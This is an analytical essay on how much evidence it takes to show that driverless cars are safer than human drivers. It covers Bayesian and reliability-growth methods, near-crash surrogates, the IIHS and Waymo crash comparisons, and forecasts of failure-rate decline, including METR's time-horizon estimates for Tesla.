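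In Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then revises those probabilities using the results. Few people can justify a probability for every possible rate, and when the test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on those starting probabilities. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor only for a confidence that the car has met an engineering goal and a floor below which the failure rate cannot go because, for example, a tyre can always burst. The method then uses the most pessimistic set of starting probabilities that fits those statements, which is why they call it conservative Bayesian inference.

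In the main example, the goal is a car 100 times as safe as the average human driver, and the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets it. The calculation pessimistically assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that the car is only just worse than a human driver, since that would be the hardest failure to detect in testing. The odds in favour of the safe car therefore start at 9 to 1. They must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the road test has to multiply them by about 2.1. Driving 69 million miles without a death is enough, because the safe car is about 2.1 times as likely as the other to do so.

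| Confidence before the road test | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

The 10% and 90% rows are Zhao and colleagues' results, and the 50% row applies their formula. An assessor who starts at 50% needs almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's mileage. The last row requires fewer miles because of the prior evidence. The road test alone would be weak evidence, since a car as deadly as the average human driver would have a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an unsolved problem how to justify a belief as strong as 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement before any road test. Their method is most useful for showing how much of a safety claim depends on the road record and how much on earlier work.

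A single death can reverse the advantage. With 90% prior confidence and one death, the formula requires about 1.56 billion miles to show that the cars are as safe as people, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 435 million. The pessimistic assumption is now that a car meeting the goal would be almost perfect, so a death suggests that this car did not meet it. The result is sensitive to the lowest failure rate assumed possible, which nobody can measure well. Zhao and colleagues set it at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Raising it to one in 10¹² would cut the requirement to about 920 million miles.

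The evidence needed to restore confidence after a failure can also depend on the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. Before any failure occurred, distinguishing between the two in the records made no difference. After one failure, an analysis that ignored the distinction could require about a thousandth of the further evidence required by one that used it. With weaker prior evidence, no amount of failure-free operation would restore the lost confidence. Operators should therefore record the type of each failure.

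The 2020 paper extends the method to software updates and new cities. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles and the company then updates it. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more without a death, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than the original car needed, because the assessor's 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied to the old version and does not carry over in full. This seems better than keeping all the old miles or discarding them, though the assessor then has the difficult task of justifying 99% instead of 80%.

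### Whether to wait for deaths at all

Some critics of Kalra and Paddock think their main mistake is focusing on deaths. They argue that a car that is much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is probably also better at avoiding fatal ones. Minor crashes are common enough to measure within a few million miles, so people could judge a car's safety long before it had driven hundreds of millions of miles.

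The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the ratio of deaths to injuries. Human drivers cause about one death for every 71 reported injuries. If driverless cars caused 80% fewer injuries and the ratio stayed the same, they would also cause 80% fewer deaths. If their injuries were twice as likely to be fatal, they would cause 60% fewer deaths, and if five times as likely, they would cause as many deaths as human drivers. If they caused only 20% fewer injuries, a small rise in the ratio would be enough to make them as deadly as human drivers. The ratio could rise if, for example, a car avoided low-speed bumps in traffic but sometimes failed to recognise a pedestrian on a fast road.

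The critics also object to measuring in miles, since a mile of empty freeway is a very different test from a mile of busy junctions. They suggest counting hours or junctions crossed instead. Kalra and Paddock's formulas work equally well with either, although human failure rates per junction are harder to find. Another complaint is that Kalra and Paddock should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. This is correct, but the change would raise the required mileage by only about 9%, since America had about 9% more deaths than fatal crashes in 2015.

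Another argument is that an operator can repair every car in a fleet at once, or take them all off the road, so a fault found after release does less harm than a fault in a medicine. This is a good reason to allow some use before proof is complete, but it does not reduce the evidence needed for proof. The critics are right that waiting also does harm if the cars are safer than human drivers, and Kalra and Paddock recognise this when they include the power of the test.

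### Estimating crashes from near misses

*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the chance of a crash in any one time step of driving between one in a million and one in a billion, so even enormous datasets give noisy estimates of the crash rate. Near-crashes are more common than even minor crashes. In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded ordinary people driving, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute counted 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes, about 11 for each crash. If that ratio held everywhere, an analyst could estimate the number of crashes by counting near-crashes and dividing by 11.

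Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, used the same study to test this idea. They defined a near-crash as an event that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre close to the vehicle's limits. Near-crashes could be used in place of crashes, they proposed, if the two had similar causes and their numbers rose and fell together. Each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with a 23% higher crash frequency. The ratio of near-crashes to crashes did not differ significantly between men and women or between light and darkness, but it did vary with traffic density, road curvature and surface condition. A ratio measured on dry, straight roads could therefore give the wrong crash rate on wet, winding ones.

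In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, drivers reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of the 14 crashes. Guo and colleagues did not think this difference ruled out using near-crashes to identify what makes driving more dangerous, which was their purpose. It is a more serious problem for estimating how often a machine will crash. A car that fails to detect an obstacle will not brake or swerve, so it may have its first crash of that kind without having recorded any similar near misses.

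Later work has not settled how far to trust the ratio. In *What is the relation between crashes from crash databases and near crashes from naturalistic data?*, Dozza (2020) notes that many researchers assume a fixed ratio although nobody has proved one for traffic, and that they have no objective definition of a near-crash. He checked whether cyclists in Gothenburg had near-crashes where other cyclists had crashed. The results pointed in the expected direction but were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 30 near-crashes. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* supports using near-crashes specifically for events of moderate and high severity, which suggests leaving out mild events even though they are the most common.

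Analysts can also use how close each near miss came, not only how many there were. Using extreme value theory, they measure the margin in each event, such as the seconds left before a collision, fit a curve to the smallest margins, and extend it to zero, where a collision occurs. Suppose a car has 1,000 events per million miles with a margin under one second, and each further reduction of 0.2 seconds makes events ten times rarer. Five reductions reach zero, which gives one collision per 100 million miles. If each reduction actually makes events only eight times rarer, the rate is one collision per 33 million miles, so a modest error in the fitted curve can change the estimated crash rate by a factor of three.

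The method has had some success. Åsljung, in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, reports that estimates from a 250,000-kilometre field test were reasonable compared with crash statistics for rear-end collisions. Rear-end collisions are common and fairly uniform, so the result may not extend to unusual crashes. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applied the theory to traffic recorded by Waymo's sensors and found the estimates reasonably precise, but some severe near misses, the events closest to a crash and where accuracy matters most, fell outside the predicted range.

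People also commonly judge safety by disengagements, which Zhao and colleagues argue against. Safety drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger, and sometimes miss a danger that passes without harm. As the car improves, they may also trust it more and watch it less closely, which could explain part of any fall in disengagements. Publishing the number of disengagements also gives companies a reason to reduce takeovers instead of accidents.

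In office work, the near misses are mistakes that staff catch, and their ratio to uncaught mistakes can change in the same way. Suppose an invoice agent makes 200 mistakes a year and a clerk catches 190 of them. An update then removes nine-tenths of the mistakes the clerk used to catch and none of the other 10. The clerk now catches 19 a year, which looks like a tenfold improvement, but 10 wrong payments still go out. To notice this, the company would have to check a random sample of the payments the clerk had approved. To show that no more than 1 in 1,000 of them was wrong, it would need to check 2,995 and find no mistakes.

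## Reading the record of driverless cars

Waymo is the only operator whose published record is long enough to test with these methods. Press reports often date its mileage totals by when they were announced, which can be about three months after the last mile counted. For example, Chowdhry's *Waymo* (2026) gave a total of 170.7 million miles in March 2026, but that count stopped in December 2025. The table dates each total by the last mile counted.

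| Miles driven through | Total driverless miles |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million |
| January 2025 | 56.7 million |
| June 2025 | 96 million |
| September 2025 | 127 million |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million |

The first two totals come from the company's peer-reviewed studies, and the others come from successive versions of its safety page. EVMagz and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) relayed the figures for June and September 2025.

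The latest total covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but leaves out newer cities such as Dallas. Waymo also counts the miles itself, so every crash rate below depends on the company's own mileage count, even when outside researchers did the rest of the work.

### The insurance institute's comparison

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an outside check on Waymo's driverless cars. The preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared the cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways.

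Their main difficulty was that companies and human drivers report different things. Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report any physical contact, so its files include a report of a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to report only crashes that cause injuries or damage above a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. They often don't report even those crashes.

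Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records from all the companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or happened while a person was driving, along with two that had no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes for 80 incidents and maybe for 79. They considered only these 159 incidents, 22% of the 736, comparable with human police reports.

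Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the 159, over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75% lower).

This result depends heavily on the sorting. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 incidents, or 7.4 per million miles, so without the sorting they would appear to crash 83% more often than people. Counting only the 25 definite cases would make their rate 88% lower than people's. Teoh and colleagues more cautiously included every "maybe" as well.

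They also checked their judgements against whether the companies' reports mentioned police involvement. The reports did so for 68% of the definite cases, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the incidents they had ruled out. This pattern suggests they sorted the incidents sensibly, but the 16% means they may have ruled out some crashes that the police did record. If 16% of Waymo's excluded driverless incidents were counted, Waymo's crash rate would still be about 44% below the human rate.

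| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

IIHS's own summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also reports the Austin crash rate as 4% higher than the human rate. That result is almost no evidence either way, because with only two crashes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. The San Francisco result is also less certain than it looks, since the upper end of its confidence interval is only just below the human rate.

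Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars from behind only 40% less often, and that smaller difference could be due to chance. We would expect this pattern from a careful driver, who can almost always avoid hitting the car ahead but has much less control over the car behind.

Changes in reporting can also create a false trend. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) says that Waymo's reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. At the 2023 rate, Waymo's 9.1 million driverless miles that year would have produced about 520 crashes, but Teoh and colleagues' sample has only 224 incidents that year for all companies. The figure probably describes Los Angeles alone, where Waymo drove 140,000 miles in 2023, so eight crashes would give a rate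 of 57. In June 2025, NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of the most trivial contacts, which would have lowered the reported rate even if the cars had not improved. Teoh and colleagues applied one standard throughout, and the rate they calculated fell much less, from 1.75 in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024.

### Waymo's figures on injuries

Waymo's own comparison covers all 271.3 million miles and focuses on more serious crashes. It includes crashes regardless of who caused them, as well as injuries to people outside the car.

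| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo says that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. This implies that its cars had about three such crashes, when human drivers would have had 58. Although three is a small number, chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%.

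Crash rates for human drivers are harder to measure than Waymo's. For Phoenix, IIHS gives 1.33 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo gives 1.95. The difference comes from Waymo's correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report, since 1.33 divided by 0.68 is 1.96. The same correction accounts for nearly all the difference in Los Angeles.

In San Francisco the two figures are 1.27 and 6.71, and the correction raises the first only to 1.87. Most of the remaining gap is probably due to geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. Waymo's choice is reasonable, but it has a large effect on the overall result because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers.

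Replacing Waymo's San Francisco figure with 1.87 would reduce its overall advantage on injury crashes from 82% to about 71%. Also removing the correction for unreported crashes in every city would reduce it to about 57%. The 82% figure is therefore one estimate among several, but even at 57%, Waymo's cars would have less than half the human rate of injury crashes.

Insurance claims provide another check, since a liability claim depends partly on who was to blame. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25 million driverless miles with those for human drivers. Property damage claims were 88% lower and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with drivers of cars built from 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so having newer vehicles explains little of Waymo's advantage.

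### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, saying it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The earlier estimate of about three deaths in ordinary traffic over Waymo's mileage used the national rate. That rate includes freeways and country roads, and it is based on the number of people killed, whereas Waymo's record is based on the number of vehicles that crashed.

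The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. On surface streets in the four cities they cover, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes.

Press reports identify two deaths in the period and cities that Waymo's total covers. In January 2025, a person driving a Tesla caused a pile-up in San Francisco in which a 27-year-old man died and an empty Waymo was hit. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona died after running into another Waymo. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* counts one more death, in Dallas in August 2026, outside both the period and the cities. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, police said that an SUV struck a pedestrian and knocked him into the path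 of the Waymo, which the company says had slowed to about 5 miles per hour. None of these reports blames the Waymo.

If Waymo's cars were as likely as human-driven ones to be in a fatal crash, they would have about a 6% chance of being in two or fewer, just above the usual 5% threshold. With one more fatal crash, the equivalent figure, for three or fewer, would have been 15%. The chance of two or fewer probably fell below 5% in late July, when Waymo's total would have reached about 286 million miles, but an assessor who stopped the count there would be choosing when to end the test after seeing the results.

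The result changes if only crashes that the car caused count as failures. Waymo's cars caused none in 271.3 million miles, so the failure-free calculation from the previous section puts their rate below 1.1 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence. A fair human rate would also leave out drivers who were not to blame. If they made up half of the 4,895, the human rate would also be 1.1, and Waymo would only just pass. Nobody has published that share for these streets, so the claim that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths is plausible but unproven.

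The record on serious injuries is much stronger, though it is also sensitive to a few bad crashes. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports a collision on 16 November that involved two Waymo cars and left one person with life-threatening injuries. Because Waymo counts each crashed vehicle separately, this crash could add two to its serious-injury total, which was about three in June.

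### What the indicators hide

The number of disengagements per mile depends on where a company tests, what it tells its safety drivers to do, and the drivers' own judgement. Suppose that drivers take over ten times per 1,000 miles in the city and once per 1,000 miles on freeways. A company that tested only in the city and then moved half of its miles to freeways would cut its rate from 10 to 5.5 without changing the software. If it then told drivers to take over near every school, the rate would rise again, even though the cars might be safer. Driverless service has no safety drivers to take over, so the measure cannot be used to track a system from testing into service.

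Remote assistance can take over part of the safety driver's role. A Waymo car in an unusual situation can request information about its surroundings from a person. Waymo says this has helped it expand safely, and that an outside audit found its programme follows industry practice. The crash rate includes the effect of this help, but crash reports do not show how often the cars request it or how many crashes would follow if nobody replied. Teoh and colleagues found that NHTSA's data also do not distinguish advising a car from steering it remotely. All of Cruise's driverless crashes were coded as having a remote operator or assistant, while all of Waymo's were coded as having no operator, although Waymo is known to use remote assistance.

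The roads also matter. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or lower, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Nobody has published mileage by speed limit, so the crash rate on slow streets is unknown, but the difference suggests that Waymo drove on them more than most people do. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the cars' reliance on city roads mapped in advance. Waymo's cities also have little snow. However, some conditions were harder for Waymo, since 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Late-night driving is generally riskier, and Waymo's figures for human drivers don't adjust for time of day.

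Many of the cars are also empty, so their crashes can't injure anyone inside. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 were driven without a passenger, according to data analysed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. 25 of the 31 crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 involving occupied cars.

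If the empty cars' crashes had caused harm as often as the others, about 29 of the 64 crashes would have involved a known or possible injury, instead of 21. Waymo's reduction in such crashes would fall from about 75% to 66%. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its cars had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. Empty seats therefore explain some of the reduction in injuries, but probably not most of it.

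Adding up all the miles also mixes old software with new. Waymo's main comparison includes every driverless mile since it began, and more than four-fifths of those miles came after the IIHS study ended. Splitting the record into smaller periods would weaken the statistics, as the company says, but a reader can still isolate recent driving by subtracting the figures in one edition of its safety page from those in the next.

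Waymo's figures through March 2026 show 94% fewer serious crashes than expected of human drivers, a reduction of 47, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. The figures through June imply three against 58. Waymo's cars therefore appear to have had no serious crashes over about 51 million miles in the second quarter, when human drivers would have had about eight. This is good evidence about the newer software, but it is provisional because Waymo does not count a crash as serious until it obtains the police report.

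### Cruise, Zoox and Tesla

Waymo's record is weak evidence about other companies. General Motors' Cruise stopped driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that people might have reported to the police, but could not calculate a rate because Cruise's mileage was not available. The same problem affects Amazon's Zoox, which had 18 crashes in California during 2026, according to Infobae. Treating Waymo's record as typical of driverless cars also introduces survivorship bias, since Waymo stayed in business partly because it avoided a crash like Cruise's.

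Researchers can learn something without mileage data by comparing the kinds of crashes each group has. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that reported driverless crashes to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. Its results fit Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell more than crashes overall. But the method cannot show how often a company's cars crash, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every kind would have the same mix.

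Tesla has two kinds of fleet, and neither provides all the data a forecaster needs. Most of its cars use driver assistance that the owner has to supervise. If the software alone would crash once every 10,000 miles and drivers prevented 99% of those crashes, the fleet would have one crash per million miles, the same as a driverless fleet whose software was 100 times as reliable. Even billions of supervised miles would show only how safe the car and driver are together. IIHS also warns that supervision has its own risks, because drivers get bored and trust the system too much.

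Comparing Waymo with Tesla's unsupervised cars would be fairer, but it would require Tesla's mileage broken down by city and by whether an employee was supervising. NHTSA does not require companies to publish any mileage, and Teoh and colleagues say that companies other than Waymo release very little or none. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the best systems already crash less than people, but that there is not enough evidence to say so of the whole industry. Waymo's results are weak evidence about Tesla's cars, which lack lidar, the laser sensors that Waymo uses.

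### Failures that keep coming back

A driverless fleet can have a low crash rate and still repeat a fault for months, as Waymo's did in construction zones. Police in Austin reported robotaxis driving around barricades into closed construction zones, according to FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*. СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report, quotes a California regulator who cited similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo issued a recall in June, but three of its cars entered another construction zone on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo on a San Francisco freeway tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

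Other failures also involved rules or signals that drivers encounter only occasionally. Austin's school district released several videos of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and local police said the cars had not followed officers' hand signals. In Dallas, a Waymo drove through a red light that the company said looked heavily dimmed from the car's lane. Federal investigators were examining 16 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in Dallas and Austin, as well as a collision with a child in a Santa Monica school zone. Waymo's injury rate includes the child's minor injuries but not illegal school bus passes in which the car hit no one.

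These incidents also complicate the statistics. The calculations above treat each crash as independent, but cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake. Three of them might well drive into the same closed construction zone one after another, which three human drivers would be unlikely to do unless they were following each other. If workers were present, one fault could cause several serious crashes in a night. A long record without such a night is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same record would be from thousands of different human drivers.

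A large fleet meets rare situations often. An American who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet a situation that arises once in a million miles about once in 77 years. Waymo's cars drive nearly four million miles a week, so they would meet it about four times a week, and a fault in handling it could recur each time until engineers fixed it. If the fault is wrongly entering closed construction zones, total mileage cannot show whether the repair worked, because most miles contain no construction zone. Waymo would need to record about 3,000 encounters with closed zones after the repair, with no wrong entries, to support a claim that its cars wrongly enter fewer than 1 in 1,000.

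## Projecting a failure rate forward

Forecasters commonly project a falling failure rate by fitting past rates to either calendar time or accumulated exposure, such as miles driven. Suppose a fleet goes from one failure per 1,000 miles to one per 2,000 in a year, while its total mileage rises from 1 million to 4 million. Extrapolating over time gives one failure per 4,000 miles a year later. Extrapolating over mileage gives the same rate only if the fleet quadruples its total again, to 16 million miles. If it drives just 3 million more miles that year, the projection is one failure per 2,650 miles or so.

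### Failures over calendar time

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared how fast AI systems were improving at several kinds of work. For driving, it used data on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), driver-assistance software that owners must supervise. The data came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two independent apps.

METR left out software versions with few city or highway miles, and weighted the rest as if owners drove equally far on each kind of road. It assumed speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, and treated an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. A version that averages 100 miles between disengagements would therefore average 2.5 hours between them, driving 50 miles at each speed. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of driving for *t* hours without a disengagement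 is e^(−*t*/2.5), which falls to 50% when *t* is 2.5 × ln 2. METR therefore multiplied each version's average time between disengagements by ln 2, or about 0.69, which makes this version's 50% time horizon about 1 hour 44 minutes.

The assumed speeds and the factor of ln 2 scale every version's horizon equally, so the growth rate depends only on the distances in the tracker. METR found that Tesla's horizon doubled about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. In software, mathematics and science questions, the doubling time was between two and six months. Each additional nine of reliability takes about 3.3 doublings, so at these rates it would take Tesla five and a half years and the other fields between 7 and 20 months.

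METR (2026) has since updated its software measurements and still finds a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period from 2019. On its running results page, METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains, at different absolute levels. That is accurate for most of the domains, but driving was improving several times more slowly.

Differences between domains in how fast time horizons grow matter much more than differences in their current length. In 2025, AI agents that operated a computer through its screen had time horizons roughly 50 times shorter than those for software work. But they were improving about as fast, and METR put them about two years behind. This fits the growth rate, since a factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at four months each. A domain where the time horizon doubles every 20 months falls further behind software every year.

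METR warns that owners may use FSD mainly in conditions they know it can handle. If they always did so to the same extent, the distances would be too long but the trend would be right. If they tried harder roads as the software improved, the trend would understate progress, and if they learned to avoid the places where it failed, the trend would overstate it. METR considers it a bigger problem that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR could not tell how to interpret the claim and says Waymo does not publish the data METR would need. The estimate dates from July 2025, and any major Tesla software release since then could have changed the trend.

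Driving was the only domain in the comparison that METR measured from everyday use instead of a benchmark. Benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and score, which helps developers train systems to do them. This could explain why driving improved the slowest, but so could something particular to Tesla, and one product is not enough to tell which.

### Failures over miles driven

Reliability engineers usually work with exposure instead. In 1964, J. T. Duane proposed a learning curve for equipment that engineers repair as it fails. If *N* is the total number of failures after *t* miles, his rule is

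*N* = *K* × *t*^(1 − *b*)

where *K* is a constant fitted to the data. Dividing by *t* gives the average failure rate so far, *K* × *t*^(−*b*), which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The current failure rate is the slope of *N*, or (1 − *b*) × *K* × *t*^(−*b*). The Crow-AMSAA model, which grew out of military testing, uses the same power law but treats failures as random events, so that an analyst can calculate margins of error.

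The growth exponent, *b*, measures how quickly failures become rarer as exposure accumulates. When *b* is zero, the failure rate does not fall. To cut the failure rate tenfold, total exposure has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/*b*).

| Growth exponent | Increase in total exposure for a tenfold fall in failures |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,150 times |
| 0.4 | 316 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times |
| 0.6 | 46 times |

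Suppose a fleet has 1,000 failures in its first million miles and an exponent of 0.5. It has averaged one failure per 1,000 miles, but its current rate is one per 2,000. The rate will reach one per 20,000 after 100 million total miles, and the fleet will have had another 9,000 failures by then. That many failures may be acceptable if they are wrong turns, but not if they are crashes.

The exponent depends on how much the faults vary in frequency. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 kinds of unusual event occurred once in a million miles, and engineers fixed each kind after its first appearance. The failure rate then falls tenfold every 2.3 million miles, so each nine takes the same additional mileage as the last. Real faults vary in frequency. If there are instead 100 kinds that each occur once in 10,000 miles, 316 kinds that each occur once in 100,000, 1,000 kinds that each occur once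 in a million, and so on, each group causes about a third as many failures as the one before but takes ten times as many miles to find. The exponent is then about 0.5, and reaching each nine takes 100 times the total mileage needed to reach the last.

### Growth curves fitted to disengagements

Zhao and colleagues, whose Bayesian method an earlier section described, also applied growth models to Waymo's test driving in California. They had 528 disengagements from 51 months and used software that fits eight such models, including Duane's. The state published only monthly totals, so they placed the disengagements at random within each month and repeated this to check that the placement made little difference. After each disengagement, the models predicted how far the cars would drive before the next one.

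The models' predictions differed, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Zhao and colleagues corrected each model for its past bias, which brought most of the predictions closer together. Their best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. The Goel-Okumoto model, which assumes that all faults are equally common, remained an optimistic outlier. No growth model has proved best for every product, and the one that has been most accurate so far can become less accurate than others as more data arrive.

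The choice of curve matters more the further ahead a forecaster looks. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) studied disengagements by Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox from December 2017 to November 2019. It multiplied each car's daily mileage by an underlying failure rate that could change over time, and tried several shapes for that rate. In one, the Musa-Okumoto curve, the rate falls more and more slowly. If the rate halves in the first year, it takes nine years to fall to a tenth of its starting value, compared with 3.3 years for an exponential decline that also halves in the first year. With only two years of noisy data, the two curves could be hard to tell apart.

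In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) fitted a simple exponential trend to monthly totals from the same data. The last column of the table shows their results converted to halving times, with 95% ranges.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Monthly change in rate | Time for the rate to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 12,100 | −2.1% | 33 months (13 months to never) |
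| Cruise | 154 | 8,300 | −7.0% | 10 months (7 to 14) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 4,400 | −13.6% | 5 months (3 to 11) |
| Zoox | 58 | 1,700 | +0.8% | Not falling (19 months to never) |

Waymo had the lowest failure rate of the four, but its rate did not clearly improve over the two years. A forecaster who looked only at the trends would have picked Pony AI, based on 43 disengagements.

Waymo's result also depends on how Pan and colleagues handled months with unusually many or few disengagements. The variance of Waymo's monthly counts around the trend was twice what it would be if disengagements were independent random events. Ignoring the extra variance would have made the margin of error about 30% too narrow and the decline look nearly significant. Changes in routes or in the mix of cars could have caused it, but the correction does not identify the cause. For Waymo, Pan and colleagues recommend continuing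 to monitor the rate instead of reporting progress.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines during his five years there, which would mean a doubling time of six to nine months. At METR's 20 months, five years would bring three doublings, slightly less than one nine. The two estimates may refer to different years and different kinds of failure, but they differ too much for either to be a safe basis for a forecast.

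His claim is best treated as a hypothesis, and testing it requires defining "work". If work means engineering effort, and a company puts in the same effort every year, each nine takes the same amount of time and the failure rate falls exponentially over time. If work means miles, the claim conflicts with Duane's power law, under which each nine takes many times as many miles as the one before.

A failure rate can fall exponentially over calendar time and also follow a power law in total mileage for a while, if the fleet grows fast enough. Waymo's total driverless mileage grew from 96 million to 271.3 million in the year to June 2026, doubling about every eight months. If the failure rate fell with the square root of total mileage (a growth exponent of 0.5), it would halve every 16 months, and each additional nine of reliability, a tenfold reduction in failures, would take about four and a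 half years. But reaching the next nine would also bring the total to 27 billion miles. If the fleet stopped growing and kept driving about 200 million miles a year, that would take around 130 years. A trend over calendar time can therefore depend on fleet growth that cannot continue forever.

To test Karpathy's hypothesis that each nine takes about the same amount of work, a company would need to measure the same kind of failure on the same kinds of road over at least three nines, and record the effort each one took. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, so measuring rates of one failure per 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million miles would take about 96,000, 960,000, 9.6 million and 96 million miles, with the software held steady during each measurement. If the third nine took ten times as many engineer-years as the first, Karpathy would be wrong even if the failure rate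 had fallen smoothly over time, because the company might have been hiring quickly. Outsiders are unlikely to see such a record soon, because companies often keep detailed field data private, as Pan and colleagues note.

AI agents could provide a quicker test than cars because they accumulate exposure faster. Patel pointed out that an agent that writes code constantly would do the equivalent of seven years of human work in much less time. It would also make its mistakes sooner, but reliability improves only if somebody notices and fixes them. Pan and colleagues suggest defining failure in advance, for example as an unsafe command or a departure from the agent's permitted environment, and counting exposure in hours of work or uses of other software. They would treat each retraining or change of permissions as a repair, so that analysts could compare the failure rate before and after it. Pan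 and colleagues say the field still lacks a shared collection of such records.

### From 1,000 miles to 526,000

Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. Suppose a car currently drives 1,000 miles between failures. To match the human rate, it has to improve by a factor of 526, which is about nine doublings (2⁹ = 512). This takes 15 years if each doubling takes 20 months, and three years if each takes the four months typical of software benchmarks. The starting point matters much less than the doubling time. If the car really drives 2,000 miles between failures, it needs one doubling fewer, which shortens the forecast by 20 months in the first case and four in the second.

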